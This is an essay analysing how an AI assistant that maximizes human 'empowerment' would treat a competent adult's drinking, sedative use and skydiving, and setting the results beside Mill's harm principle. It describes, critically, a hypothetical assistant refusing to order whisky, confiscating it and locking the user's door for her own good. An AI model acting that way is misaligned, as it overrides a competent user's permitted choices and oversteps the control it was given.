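# Drinking, Drugs and Dangerous Sports under an AI Assistant That Maximizes Human Empowerment

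## What empowerment measures and what paternalism means

In research on artificial intelligence, empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a person, can change what happens next through its actions. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005. Other researchers have since proposed it as a goal for AI assistants, which would act to maximize how much the people they serve could bring about. Paternalism, a much older subject in moral and political philosophy, is interference with people's choices, against their will, for their own good. Both subjects are relevant when someone chooses to become less capable for a while or to risk death.

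### Three choices

Suppose three people each have an AI assistant that runs their shopping, diary, messages and door locks. All three are competent adults, which here means they are of sound mind and know what they are about to do.

The first person is at home on a Friday night with a bottle of whisky and two friends who are staying over. She plans to get drunk. By eleven she will be clumsy and slow to follow an argument, by one she will be asleep, and she will have a headache until Saturday afternoon. She has no car, and nobody depends on her before Sunday.

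The second takes one dose of a sedating recreational drug, also at home. He has taken it before and has measured the dose. For about four hours, until it wears off, he will barely be able to stand or talk, and for part of that time nobody could wake him. There is also a small chance that he stops breathing.

The third, a licensed skydiver, has booked a parachute jump for Sunday morning. Her risk is easier to quantify. The United States Parachute Association's *How Safe is Skydiving?* lists 16 civilian deaths in the US in 2025 and an estimated 3.47 million jumps, or about one death per 217,000 jumps. The rate is approximate because the number of jumps comes from a survey of members. Jumpers needed the reserve parachute about once in every 726 jumps. Most accidents come from human error, often an experienced jumper misjudging a landing under a working parachute.

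People who drink or take drugs are certain to lose a good deal of capacity and very likely to regain it, whereas skydivers will probably lose none but have a tiny chance of losing all of it.

### Counting what a person could do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, drew on strategy games such as Othello, where the number of moves open to a player is a good rough guide to the strength of the position. They suggested that, similarly, sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each gives its owner more options.

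To turn the idea into a quantity, they treated the world as a communication channel. A person's possible actions go in at one end and the states that follow come out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that the inputs can reliably carry to the outputs. Write A for the action, S′ for the state that follows, and p(a) for the probabilities with which the person might pick each action. Then

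E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′), the mutual information between action and result, measures how much an observer who sees only the result learns, on average, about which action was taken. It equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the result before the action is known, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known.

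If every action has one definite result, the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all the results are equally likely, and then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. Empowerment in a world without noise is therefore just the logarithm of the number of different results, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put it in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*.

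A person in front of four light switches, each with its own lamp, can produce 16 patterns of light. That makes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. With one lamp broken there are 8 patterns and 3 bits. With all four broken she can flick the switches in as many combinations as before, but there is only one result, darkness, and log₂ 1 = 0. (This takes the lamps to be all that matters about the state. Designers have to decide what belongs in S′, and the decision affects every score.)

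Noise also lowers empowerment. A switch that a person can set reliably gives her one bit. If her hand slips one time in ten and leaves the switch the wrong way, it gives her about 0.53 bits, counting the intended flick as the action. If the switch is equally likely to end up either way whatever she intends, it gives her none. So a person can lose empowerment through clumsiness alone, even though she nominally still has every option.

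The maximum in the formula is taken over every way of choosing actions, including ways no real person would choose. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) stress in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this maximizing behaviour is used to score a state, not to predict what the human will do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent at the top of a cliff. The agent may prefer a place where it has the option of jumping, but it would not jump, because it would have few options or none at the bottom. If its footing is uncertain, it will keep back from the edge.

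### How far ahead to look

The horizon is how far into the future the measure counts the outcomes a person could reach. An agent that can step up, down, left or right on an endless grid has four possible positions after one step, which gives a score of 2 bits. After ten steps it could be on any of 121 squares, which gives 6.9 bits. The score grows slowly in a uniform world like this one, but Klyubin and colleagues found that it jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include something new, such as an object the agent could move.

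Those figures count only where the agent ends up. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole paths and let the person react to events along the way. The same ten steps can trace about a million paths, which are worth 20 bits. The difference is considerable for anything people do for its own sake. A pleasant evening that leaves the world as it would otherwise have been adds to a count of paths but not to a count of end states.

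Death scores zero under either version. A dead person's possible actions all have the same result, so there is only one possible outcome, and the logarithm of one is zero. Nobody has to write "avoid death" into the objective or decide how bad death is. Salge and colleagues showed this in a simulated world of blocks crossed by a stream of lava. An agent that touched the lava died, and from then on its movement commands did nothing. The program contained no penalty for dying. At each turn the agent took the action that led to the highest estimated empowerment, looking 15 steps ahead, and it regularly picked up a block of earth, laid it over the stream and crossed without touching the lava.

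Unconsciousness has the same effect while it lasts. If a person stays unconscious until the horizon, nothing they could try makes any difference, so their empowerment is zero. If they wake before the horizon, the things they could do after waking count again. With a horizon of ten minutes, a sound sleeper therefore has the same empowerment as a dead person. Distinguishing a temporary loss from a permanent one requires a longer horizon or some way of adding up scores over the hours that follow. The formula doesn't specify how long the horizon should be.

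### A person's empowerment as a machine's goal

Most early work had an agent maximize its own empowerment. Salge and Polani described how a robot could maximize a human's instead. The channel then runs from the human's actions to what the human can perceive afterwards. The robot predicts the state that each of its own possible actions would lead to and calculates the human's empowerment in that state. It then takes the action with the highest value.

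They offered this as a substitute for the First Law of Robotics, the rule in Isaac Asimov's stories that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Their practical objection to the First Law was that a robot would have to understand the word "harm", and human lawyers still argue about what it covers. A machine can compute a channel capacity, given a model of what the person can do and perceive.

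In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot would go there. It would also avoid getting too close to the person, because it would block their movement. In a computer game they describe, a companion character that works in a similar way kills enemies that are about to shoot the player.

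Salge and Polani did not present the idea as a complete ethics for robots, and they named the time horizon as a critical limitation. A robot of this kind might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would have to look much further ahead to handle choices whose harms and benefits lie far apart in time. Their examples also include no one who is attracted to the hazard, such as the laser in the simulation, so the people in them presumably want what the robot does.

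### Why designers want a goal that ignores what people want

An assistant is usually built to infer what a person wants and then help them get it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists the familiar reasons this is hard: people act against their stated goals, do not always know their goals, and change their minds, and an assistant that optimizes a mistaken guess can do real damage. The paper compares a good assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make its own decisions rather than dictating the best outcome. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants built on language models. Without trying to infer the human's goal, the assistant fills in the predictable parts of a text or program and leaves the important decisions to the human. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) also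 seek an objective that does not depend on knowing anyone's actual goals, but they replace channel capacity with their own measure. This measure, goal-based power, adds up how likely a person is to attain each of many possible goals.

The approach has some mathematical support. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, with a long enough horizon, maximizing a variant of empowerment guarantees a minimum for how well people do on average by their own standards. The variant uses the way people actually behave in place of the maximum over all behaviour. The proof assumes, among other things, that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Human goals are less evenly spread, since a fair number of people would like to be drunk on a Friday night and hardly anyone wants most of the other possible outcomes.

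The approach is attractive because the assistant does not need to know what a person wants, but this is also the difficulty in the three cases. The formula includes neither the drinker's wish for a drink nor her consent, so the assistant will make no use of either.

### Paternalism, soft and hard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* sets out three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will make the person better off or otherwise serve that person's interests or values. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* gives legal examples, including laws that require motorcyclists to wear helmets, ban swimming where no lifeguard is on duty, and control drugs that may harm the user without leading to antisocial conduct. A law against drunk driving would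 not be paternalistic if its purpose is to protect other people on the road.

Conduct is self-regarding when it directly affects only the person who engages in it, or affects others only with their consent. The drinker's friends have chosen to stay the night, and the skydiver's pilot has agreed to fly. All three cases are therefore self-regarding, so nobody can justify interference by pointing to a victim.

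Philosophers disagree about whether any justification is left. On the soft view, which the American philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out in detail, others may prevent self-harming conduct only when it is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines it in much the same way, by whether the person chose the action "in a substantially voluntary way". Hard paternalism is the view that preventing harm to self can justify interference even with a fully voluntary choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a case adapted from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and he speaks only Japanese, so nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until it is clear whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist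 might keep hold of him. ("Soft" in this sense has nothing to do with nudging, the practice of arranging choices so that people drift towards the better one.)

Much of this literature is about what the state may do with the criminal law, but the wider sense of "paternalism" also covers institutions and private individuals, and it extends naturally to machines that act for them. It is less clear whether an assistant that maximizes empowerment meets the third condition, because it doesn't estimate the drinker's welfare. If it keeps the whisky from her, it does so to preserve what she can do that night, which is for her good only if being able to do more is part of her good. Still, its designers gave it this objective to protect and support her, so calling it paternalistic seems fair.

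What should an assistant do when a competent adult chooses to reduce their capacity temporarily, or to risk losing it? For the drinker, it could order the whisky, mention the likely headache on Saturday, decline to place the order, or lock the cupboard.

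## What an empowerment objective says about a drink, a drug and a parachute jump

An assistant that maximizes empowerment would choose between ordering the whisky and locking the cupboard by comparing how much capacity the drinker can expect to have in each case. A simple model with 16 possible actions can supply the numbers. A real person has far more options, and some of the error rates are guesses, so the model is only illustrative, but it shows which assumptions the assistant's choice depends on.

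### From the cliff edge to the cupboard

If Salge and Polani's agent jumped off the cliff, it would either break in the fall or face a slow climb back up. Drinking and taking the sedative are like the climb, since the lost capacity returns after some hours. A parachute jump carries a small risk of serious injury or death, which is like breaking in the fall. The agent on the cliff decides only for itself, so an objective that makes it value being at the edge and avoid the drop leads to sensible behaviour. An assistant with the same objective is dealing with another person, who wants to drink, take the sedative or jump.

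Being drunk makes the outcome of almost everything a person does less certain, so the model represents it as noise, like the unsteady footing that keeps the agent back from the edge.

### Four drunk hours

Suppose that at any moment the drinker can choose among 16 actions, each with its own result. Sober, she always gets the result she intends, which gives her log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Drunk, she gets a wrong result with probability e, and each of the 15 wrong results is equally likely. Her capacity is then

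C = log₂ 16 − H(e) − e log₂ 15

The binary entropy, H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e), is an observer's uncertainty about whether she slipped. The last term is the uncertainty about which wrong result she got, and it counts only in the fraction e of cases where she slipped. The noise affects all 16 actions in the same way, so she achieves the maximum by using them equally often.

With e = 0.3 the two losses are 0.88 and 1.17 bits, which leaves 1.95 bits. She still does what she intends seven times out of ten, but she has lost slightly more than half her capacity. Capacity falls fastest at low error rates, and an error rate of 10% already removes 0.86 bits.

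Losses of different lengths can be compared in bit-hours, where one bit-hour is one bit of empowerment held for one hour. If she is drunk from nine until one, she loses 2.05 bits for four hours, or 8.2 bit-hours. The model includes only waking hours, so the night's sleep adds no loss. A seven-hour headache on Saturday that makes her slip one time in 20 would add 3.4 bit-hours, but the comparisons here leave it out.

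Salge and Polani point out that uncertainty about results lowers the empowerment score in the same way whether it comes from the world or from errors in the machine's model. An assistant that is bad at predicting drunk people would therefore overestimate how much capacity they lose.

### What alcohol does to the flow of information

Psychologists have measured something close to this. Jennings, Wood and Lawrence (1976), in *Effects of graded doses of alcohol on speed-accuracy tradeoff*, tested five men on five days, with a different dose each day. A man heard one of two tones and had to press the matching key before a light came on, between 175 and 375 milliseconds after the tone. The experimenters varied this deadline to see how much accuracy he gained by taking longer. They expressed accuracy as the information transmitted from tone to key. This is mutual information, the quantity that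 empowerment maximizes, though empowerment applies it to a person's action and its result.

When sober, the men gained 0.00645 bits for each extra millisecond. On the highest dose, which brought their average blood alcohol to 0.11%, they gained 0.00338, or 48% less. The model's loss with 30% slips is similar, at 51%. This agreement is encouraging, but the experiment had only five men, and Williams, Lester and Rundell (1976), in *Effects of Alcohol on Human Information Processing*, found a smaller effect when they repeated it with 12. At about 0.10% blood alcohol, the rate fell by 31% on both of their tasks. In the model, about 16% slips produce a loss of that size, and the total loss over the evening is then 5.0 bit-hours.

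Later studies found similar effects. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a 2014 review, covers several studies that varied both dose and speed, and in each, alcohol reduced the gain in accuracy per unit of time. *A diffusion model decomposition of the effects of alcohol* (2012) found that even a moderate dose slowed information processing on a task that involved judging moving dots. In *Temporal Dynamics of Subtle Cognitive Change*, volunteers still did worse on a symbol test 180 minutes after drinking.

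The 30% figure may be too harsh. In both 1976 experiments, alcohol made no difference to the fastest and least accurate answers. It made the slower, more careful ones less accurate, and Williams and colleagues concluded that a moderately drunk person can stay accurate by taking more time. To reach 0.9 bits, their volunteers needed about 40 milliseconds longer than when sober. An evening at home has no such deadline, so the loss from the whisky depends partly on whether a designer counts bits per action or bits per second. In *Acute Alcohol Effects on Response Inhibition Depend on Response Automatization*, 30 people with about 0.1% blood alcohol gave 87.7% correct responses, against 91.7% when sober. If drinking only raises the error rate from 8% to 12%, the drinker loses 1.1 bit-hours over four hours.

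Alcohol may also change what people try to do. In *Impairment of cognition, risk-taking, and self-perception by alcohol*, a very large dose had no effect on skill at two video games, but players took more risks in the driving game. Channel capacity does not reflect this change, because it is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions and so does not depend on which actions a person tends to choose.

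### The sedative

If the man who takes the sedative were unconscious for all four hours, with zero bits of empowerment, he would lose 16 bit-hours. That is about twice the loss from the evening's drinking, even at a 30% slip rate.

He is not unconscious the whole time, though. If he can still press a button to call for help during two of the four hours, he can reliably signal yes or no, which is worth one bit, and the loss falls to 14 bit-hours. An assistant could make this possible by putting the button in his hand. Salge and Polani describe the general effect, which is that a robot that responds consistently to a person's actions extends what that person can do. The assistant could similarly help the drinker by checking what she meant before acting on a garbled request. If that cut her effective error rate from 30% to 10%, she would lose 3.4 bit-hours over the evening.

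### The jump

Someone with 40 years to live, who has 4 bits of empowerment during the 16 hours a day she is awake, has about 934,000 bit-hours ahead of her. She would lose all of them if she died, so the expected loss from a parachute jump is 934,000 multiplied by the chance that it kills her. At the 2025 American rate of one death in 217,000 jumps, that is 4.3 bit-hours.

The death rate per jump varies a lot from year to year because there are so few deaths. According to USPA, the American parachute association, it was one in 431,000 in 2024 and twice that rate in 2025. The worst year since 2004 was 2008, at about one in 87,000. The systematic review *Recreational Skydiving—Really That Dangerous?* gives German, British and American rates for 2017 ranging from about one in 333,000 to one in 143,000.

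BASE jumping, parachuting from cliffs and other fixed objects, is far more dangerous. Brodmann Maeder, Andenmatten and colleagues (2023), in *BASE Jumping in the Lauterbrunnen Valley*, counted 39 deaths in ten years at a famous Swiss site. Nobody recorded the number of jumps, but the presidents of the Swiss Base Association estimated 5,000 to 20,000 a year, which implies a risk of death per jump between one in 5,100 and one in 1,300. An earlier study in Norway found a risk of about one in 2,500.

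| Choice | Chance of death | Expected cost in bit-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four drunk hours, 30% slips | left out | 8.2 |
| Four hours unconscious | left out | 16 |
| Skydive, US, 2024 | 1 in 431,000 | 2.2 |
| Skydive, US, 2025 | 1 in 217,000 | 4.3 |
| Skydive, US, 2008 | 1 in 87,000 | 10.8 |
| BASE jump, lower estimate | 1 in 5,100 | 182 |
| BASE jump, higher estimate | 1 in 1,300 | 729 |

With a 30% slip rate, the evening's drinking reduces empowerment more than a skydive does at the rate for any year since 2004 except 2005 and 2008. A person who gets drunk once a week loses about 430 bit-hours a year, roughly as much as someone who makes a hundred jumps. With the milder error rates, skydiving can reduce empowerment more than drinking.

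Injuries hardly affect the result. The systematic review reports that 0.06% of jumps at two large skydiving events led to treatment in an emergency department. Even if each of those injuries reduced empowerment by a whole bit for six weeks, they would add only 0.4 bit-hours to the average loss per jump.

The man on the sedative also runs a small risk that he will stop breathing and die. If that risk is one in 58,000, it reduces his expected empowerment by another 16 bit-hours, which doubles his total loss for the evening. An assistant that predicts it can't stop him from taking the drug therefore has a strong reason to make sure someone is watching him.

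The expected loss from a fatal risk is also proportional to the years a person has left. A skydiver with ten years to live would lose an expected 1.1 bit-hours from a jump, compared with 4.3 for her younger friend. The assistant would therefore object less to dangerous sports as people age, but its objection to drinking would stay the same.

### Other ways of adding up

The goal-based measure gives a different result for the same evening. Heitzig and Potham take a person's chance of attaining each possible goal, raise it to a power, add up the results and take the logarithm. They suggest a power of 2, which makes two certain options worth more than two options with a 50% chance each. With 16 goals and a 70% chance of attaining whichever one she pursues, the drinker has log₂ (16 × 0.7²) = 2.97 bits. Four such hours reduce her empowerment by 4.1 bit-hours, slightly less than the skydive does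 at the 2025 rate.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also deliberately make it hard for a good hour to compensate for a very bad one, rather than simply adding the hours together. One version that fits their conditions gives each hour a penalty of one divided by the square of the effective number of goals the person could attain. That number is 16 when the drinker is sober, about 7.8 when she is drunk, and 1 for someone unconscious or dead, so the penalties are 1/256, about 1/61 and 1. The skydive then adds about 22 times as much penalty as the drinking, and the sedative about 80 times as much.

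This seems closer to how most people would rank the three, because being tipsy is very different from being unconscious. But the ranking depends on the curve the designers chose, and they chose it to limit trade-offs between people and between times. Their assistant also maximizes only softly, meaning it takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. Without discounting, the drunk evening changes the lifetime total by about one part in 18,000. Unless the designers made the assistant extremely sensitive to small differences, it would order the whisky about half the time.

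### Fetching the bottle

Suppose there is no whisky in the house and the drinker asks the stricter kind of assistant, which always takes the best action, to order some. Having a bottle within reach would increase the number of things she could do from 16 to 17, and so raise her empowerment from 4 bits to log₂ 17, or about 4.09. Over four hours that adds 0.35 bit-hours, while drinking the whisky reduces the total by 8.2. Ordering it therefore raises her expected empowerment only if the chance that she will drink it is below 0.35/8.2, or about 4%. The assistant declines because she has just said that she wants to drink it.

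The threshold is about 2% for the sedative and about 8% for a skydive at the 2025 rate. So the assistant would readily supply all these things to people who are unlikely to use them.

The threshold is the same when the whisky is already in the cupboard. Locking it away reduces her empowerment by 0.35 bit-hours and prevents a loss of 8.2 if she would have drunk it. An assistant that would not fetch the whisky would therefore also confiscate it, because declining to help and interfering count the same in the sum. It might even lock the front door if it expected her to go out and get drunk. If keeping her indoors halved the number of things she could do, she would lose one bit, or 4 bit-hours over the evening, which is less than the 8.2 she would lose by getting drunk.

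The results are odder when timing is taken into account. One extra option is worth 1.4 bit-hours per waking day, so six days with an unopened bottle make up for the night on which she drinks it. The assistant would therefore order whisky on a Saturday for her to drink the following Friday, but would not order it on the Friday itself. It would do better still by taking the bottle away on Friday afternoon, before she drinks it.

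All this assumes that the assistant predicts what she will do. The original definition includes no such prediction. Under it, an extra action can never lower the score, because the score is a maximum over probability distributions, including those that give the action a probability of zero. An assistant that scores only what the drinker could do would order the whisky, bring the ice and pour the fourth glass because she could leave them untouched, and it would supply a lethal dose of the sedative for the same reason.

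Heitzig and Potham object to this feature of channel capacity because the pattern of behaviour that achieves the maximum "has no real use". Their own measure starts from a model of how people actually behave. Cannell (2022) points out in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing the right characters into a computer. A naive calculation of capacity counts that money as already theirs, though nobody could work out what to type. Stopping after one glass is much easier, but the calculation likewise counts it as within the drinker's power just because it is physically possible.

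A poor prediction can be worse than none. Salge and Polani describe a companion character in a computer game whose model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The companion kept out of the player's line of fire until the programmers had it assume the player's goodwill. An assistant that treated the drinker's 17 actions as equally likely would put the chance of her drinking at one in 17, or 5.9%. Because that is just above the threshold, the assistant would refuse whisky to everybody, including people who never drink.

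### Discounting and short horizons

The calculations so far count an hour 30 years from now as much as an hour tonight. Heitzig and Potham discount the future, as designers of planning systems usually do, and this changes some of the three cases much more than others. The table applies a continuous discount to plain bit-hours, assuming 30% slips for the drinker and the 2025 rate for the skydive.

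| Discount | Four drunk hours | Skydive | BASE jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 4.3 | 182–729 |
| 5% a year | 8.2 | 1.9 | 79–315 |
| 10% a year | 8.2 | 1.1 | 45–179 |
| A year from now counts half | 8.2 | 0.16 | 6.6–26 |

Discounting shrinks the loss from death far more than the loss from drinking, because drinking reduces a person's capacity tonight, while most of the hours that death takes away are decades off. At the steepest discount rate in the table, a BASE jump at the lower estimate of its risk counts as a smaller expected loss of capacity than a night of whisky. A designer might choose a discount rate to make the computation manageable without noticing that it also determines how much weight the assistant gives to a person's death.

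A short horizon has the same effect, but more extreme. If the assistant adds up empowerment over only the next 16 waking hours, she can lose at most 64 bit-hours by dying. The expected loss from the skydive is then 0.0003 bit-hours, while the loss from drinking is still 8.2, so the assistant would rather she took a one-in-eight chance of dying than drink. With a ten-minute horizon, it would hardly object to her first glass, because most of the effect comes later.

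Another option is to use the original definition, which doesn't add up hours and depends only on the states a person could reach by the end of the horizon. If the horizon ends at Sunday lunchtime, Friday's drinking barely reduces empowerment, because the drinker has had all of Saturday evening and Sunday morning to act with a clear head. The morning's parachute jump reduces it by 4 bits multiplied by the chance of death. The choice of horizon therefore determines whether the assistant objects to the drinker or to the skydiver.

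Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues that shows the effect of a short planning horizon. In a simple grid world, an assistant with no information about another agent's reward tried to keep that agent's choices open. The other agent was trying to enter a narrow tunnel with a large reward at the far end. The assistant blocked its way when planning over a short horizon, because there were few options inside the tunnel, but moved aside when the horizon was longer.

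Looking further ahead stops the assistant's meddling in the case of the tunnel. It would also work for an operation under general anaesthetic, which loses the patient as many bit-hours as the sedative but may add years of capacity afterwards. It works less well for the whisky, because the drinker has the same 4 bits after the drunk evening as before it. Looking further ahead makes the evening's loss a smaller share of the total, but adds no later gain to offset it.

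### What never enters the sum

None of these figures includes the pleasure of the evening or of the jump. The loss from four drunk hours would be the same 8.2 bit-hours if the whisky tasted foul and the friends were dull. The objective gives no value to people's reasons for drinking, taking the drug or jumping, so any loss of empowerment, however small, is enough to count against these activities.

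An empowerment objective can count enjoyment indirectly, through its effects on later capacity, and tiny gains are enough to offset the losses. A friendship that gives the drinker one more option, such as borrowing a van, adds 0.087 bits and makes up for the whole evening in about 94 waking hours. A skydive would make up for its own loss if it left the jumper bolder and so permanently raised the jumper's empowerment by a fifty-thousandth of a bit. A defender of the objective could reasonably say that a well-informed assistant would take such gains into account and would seldom object to a night out with friends.

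But then the verdict depends on forecasts that nobody could make accurately. Counting later gains would also mistake why the evening is valuable. The drinker isn't seeing her friends to get access to a van, and someone who drinks alone or makes a last jump before giving up the sport may gain nothing later.

### The case for accepting the verdict

The best argument for the objective starts from how little an assistant can know about a person's aims. Whatever the drinker wants next year, she will probably need to be alive and able to think and move. Cannell argues that an AI doesn't need to learn a detailed model of human values, because nearly all long-term goals depend on the same intermediate ones, such as health, knowledge and wealth. Cannell adds that the values that depart most from empowerment are the most likely to change, so a machine that fixed them in place could do great harm.

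This is somewhat persuasive in the three cases. An assistant that tried to maximize the drinker's satisfaction would have to guess whether on Saturday she will be glad she spent the evening drinking, and it might learn to flatter her or keep her drinking. The empowerment objective requires no such guess. It makes the assistant check that the sedated man is breathing and that the skydiver's reserve parachute is in order, even if nobody has written these duties down. It also gives the right answer when a person is about to take the wrong pills by mistake.

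Cannell compares the assistant's conduct to the golden rule, saying it does for someone what it would want done for itself in their place, if it were either selfish or sufficiently concerned with the long term. The drinker could be either of these and still want the whisky. Only someone who cared solely about long-run capacity would be certain to want the whisky kept away.

The argument from later aims also supports some of the assistant's objections much more than others. A BASE jump puts every later aim at risk, which is a serious reason for concern even if it does not settle what the assistant may do about it. The whisky puts almost none at risk, because the drinker loses only what she might have done on Friday night and Saturday morning, and on Friday night she was already doing what she wanted.

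## Mill's harm principle applied to drink, drugs and danger

The drinker's wish to get drunk on Friday night adds nothing to a total in bit-hours. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave such wishes far more weight. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that people may use power over an adult against her will only "to prevent harm to others". Her own good, physical or moral, is a reason to argue or plead with her, but not to force her or punish her for carrying on. By power Mill meant the pressure of public opinion as well as the law.

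Mill's harm principle protects self-regarding conduct, meaning conduct that doesn't directly affect others. Mill counted only direct effects because almost anything that affects one person can affect others through her.

Mill excluded children and anyone else who still needs other people's care. He also excluded peoples in what he called "backward states of society", for whom he thought despotism legitimate if it improved them. Hardly anyone now defends that exclusion. None of the exclusions applies to three competent adults.

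Mill's harm principle treats competence as a threshold. David Brink (2007), in *Notes to Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, notes that someone who barely meets it gets the same protection from paternalism as the most capable person alive, though the two are likely to fare very differently when left alone. He considers keeping the threshold and giving less capable people more non-coercive help, such as tutoring. Maximizing empowerment involves no such threshold. The assistant would apply the same calculation to a 15-year-old who asked for whisky as to a woman of 40, and would treat them differently only if the results differed.

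### Mill's reasons

Mill treated utility as the final test in ethics and did not rest the harm principle on a natural right to be left alone. He therefore had to show that people do better on the whole when others may advise but not compel them.

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can, and cares more about the outcome. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, may not fit the individual. He thought the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct was that the public probably interferes wrongly and in the wrong place. A majority judges its own interests when it makes rules about harm to others, but when it makes rules about private conduct it enforces some people's opinion of what is good for other people, and often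 only its own distaste. The Puritans, for example, tried to suppress music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power.

Mill also thought that people become capable by choosing, because judgement and self-control, like muscles, improve only with use. Other people might guide someone along a good path and keep him "out of harm's way" without his ever needing these faculties, but Mill asked what his "comparative worth as a human being" would then be. An empowerment objective could account for part of this argument. If deciding for herself on Fridays makes the drinker better at carrying out her decisions later, a model that looks far enough ahead will count that gain. The objective would not address Mill's question about worth, which concerned what sort of person she becomes rather than how much she can bring about.

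The claim about knowledge drew criticism from the start. Gerald Dworkin quotes the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who saw no proof that most adults know and pursue their own interests so well that compulsion could never help them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill gave the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man with settled desires. Mill allowed exceptions in his *Principles of Political Economy*. He trusted people's judgement when it rests on present, personal experience, but much less when they make an irrevocable decision about what will be best for them in the distant future. The man with the sedative has taken it before and the skydiver has a licence, so there is fairly good reason to trust their judgement, and less reason to trust a first-time user's. However, Mill was discussing government intervention in general in that passage, including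 measures that compel nobody.

These reasons also leave room for some paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that the arguments from ignorance and from the abuse of power count only against paternalism that fails to leave the person better off. The argument from choosing goes further, because if using one's judgement is a large part of a good life, it is hard to benefit people by bypassing their judgement. Even so, paternalism could still succeed in rare cases. Dworkin concludes that Mill must also have relied on the idea that coercing people for their own good denies their status as independent agents.

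Whatever its grounds, Mill's ban on paternalism makes no exception for large harms to oneself. Richard Arneson, in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), reads the ban as absolute and regards Feinberg's rule about voluntariness as a severe qualification of it. Mill did think that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should not be enforced, but it is disputed whether that exception can extend to drugs.

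### What he wrote about drink, poisons and a bridge

Mill wrote in the last chapter of *On Liberty* that ordinary drunkenness is "not a fit subject for legislative interference". He made an exception for anyone convicted of violence under the influence of drink. The law could place that person under a special restriction, with a penalty for getting drunk again and a heavier sentence for any offence committed while drunk. Mill also thought that soldiers and policemen should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk.

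When Mill was writing, nearly half the American states had banned the sale of alcoholic drinks, although several had since repealed the ban. A British association called the Alliance was campaigning for a similar law. Its secretary argued that selling drink is a social act and therefore open to regulation. Mill agreed that trade is a social act but replied that the ban restricts the buyer. He wrote that the state might just as well forbid someone to drink wine as deliberately make it impossible for him to get any. He objected to the ban on importing opium into China for the same reason.

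Mill also argued that a tax meant to make drink harder to get differs from prohibition only in degree, because it prohibits drink for people who can no longer afford it and fines everyone else for a particular taste. But a government has to raise money, and it may choose to tax the goods people can best do without, especially those it thinks harmful beyond a very moderate quantity. Mill therefore approved of taxing stimulants up to the point that brings in the most revenue, if the state needs it all. He accepted licensing rules that keep order in pubs, but he said that limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation treated working people as children.

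A buyer can take a poison or give it to someone else. Mill would let the state require a warning label, since the buyer cannot wish not to know that it is poisonous. The state could also make the seller record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the stated purpose, so that a poisoner would be easier to catch. People do slip sedatives into other people's drinks, so a register would make sense for the second man's drug. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, because it would make legitimate purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. Most countries now require a certificate of this kind for many sedatives, so it is easy to see why Hart, as Dworkin quotes him, thought Mill's protests in this chapter might look "fantastic" to modern readers.

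Mill's closest example to a dangerous sport is crossing an unsafe bridge. If someone is about to cross and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this no real infringement of liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the water. But when there is only a danger of harm, not a certainty, only the person himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Others may then warn him but not hold him back, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Feinberg later developed these conditions into a test of voluntariness.

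Mill still wanted people to make much more effort for each other's good, and thought they could press advice on someone who had not asked for it. He also allowed them to think less of a drinker and avoid his company, though not to make a show of avoiding him. They could not inflict further unpleasantness to punish him. An assistant that followed Mill would tell the drinker about Saturday's headache, but would not play her messages late on Saturday to teach her a lesson.

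### From society to a machine

Mill's principle covers more than the state, although most of his examples concern legislation and applying it to an assistant extends it. He applied it to mankind acting "individually or collectively", and he meant it to cover families, including relations between husbands and wives. A husband who locked the drinks cupboard against his wife for her own good would be violating it. Extending the principle from the husband to a machine that controls her locks, orders and messages seems a short step. Whether the machine itself can do wrong hardly matters, because the people who choose its objective and put it in charge of her front door are exercising power over her.

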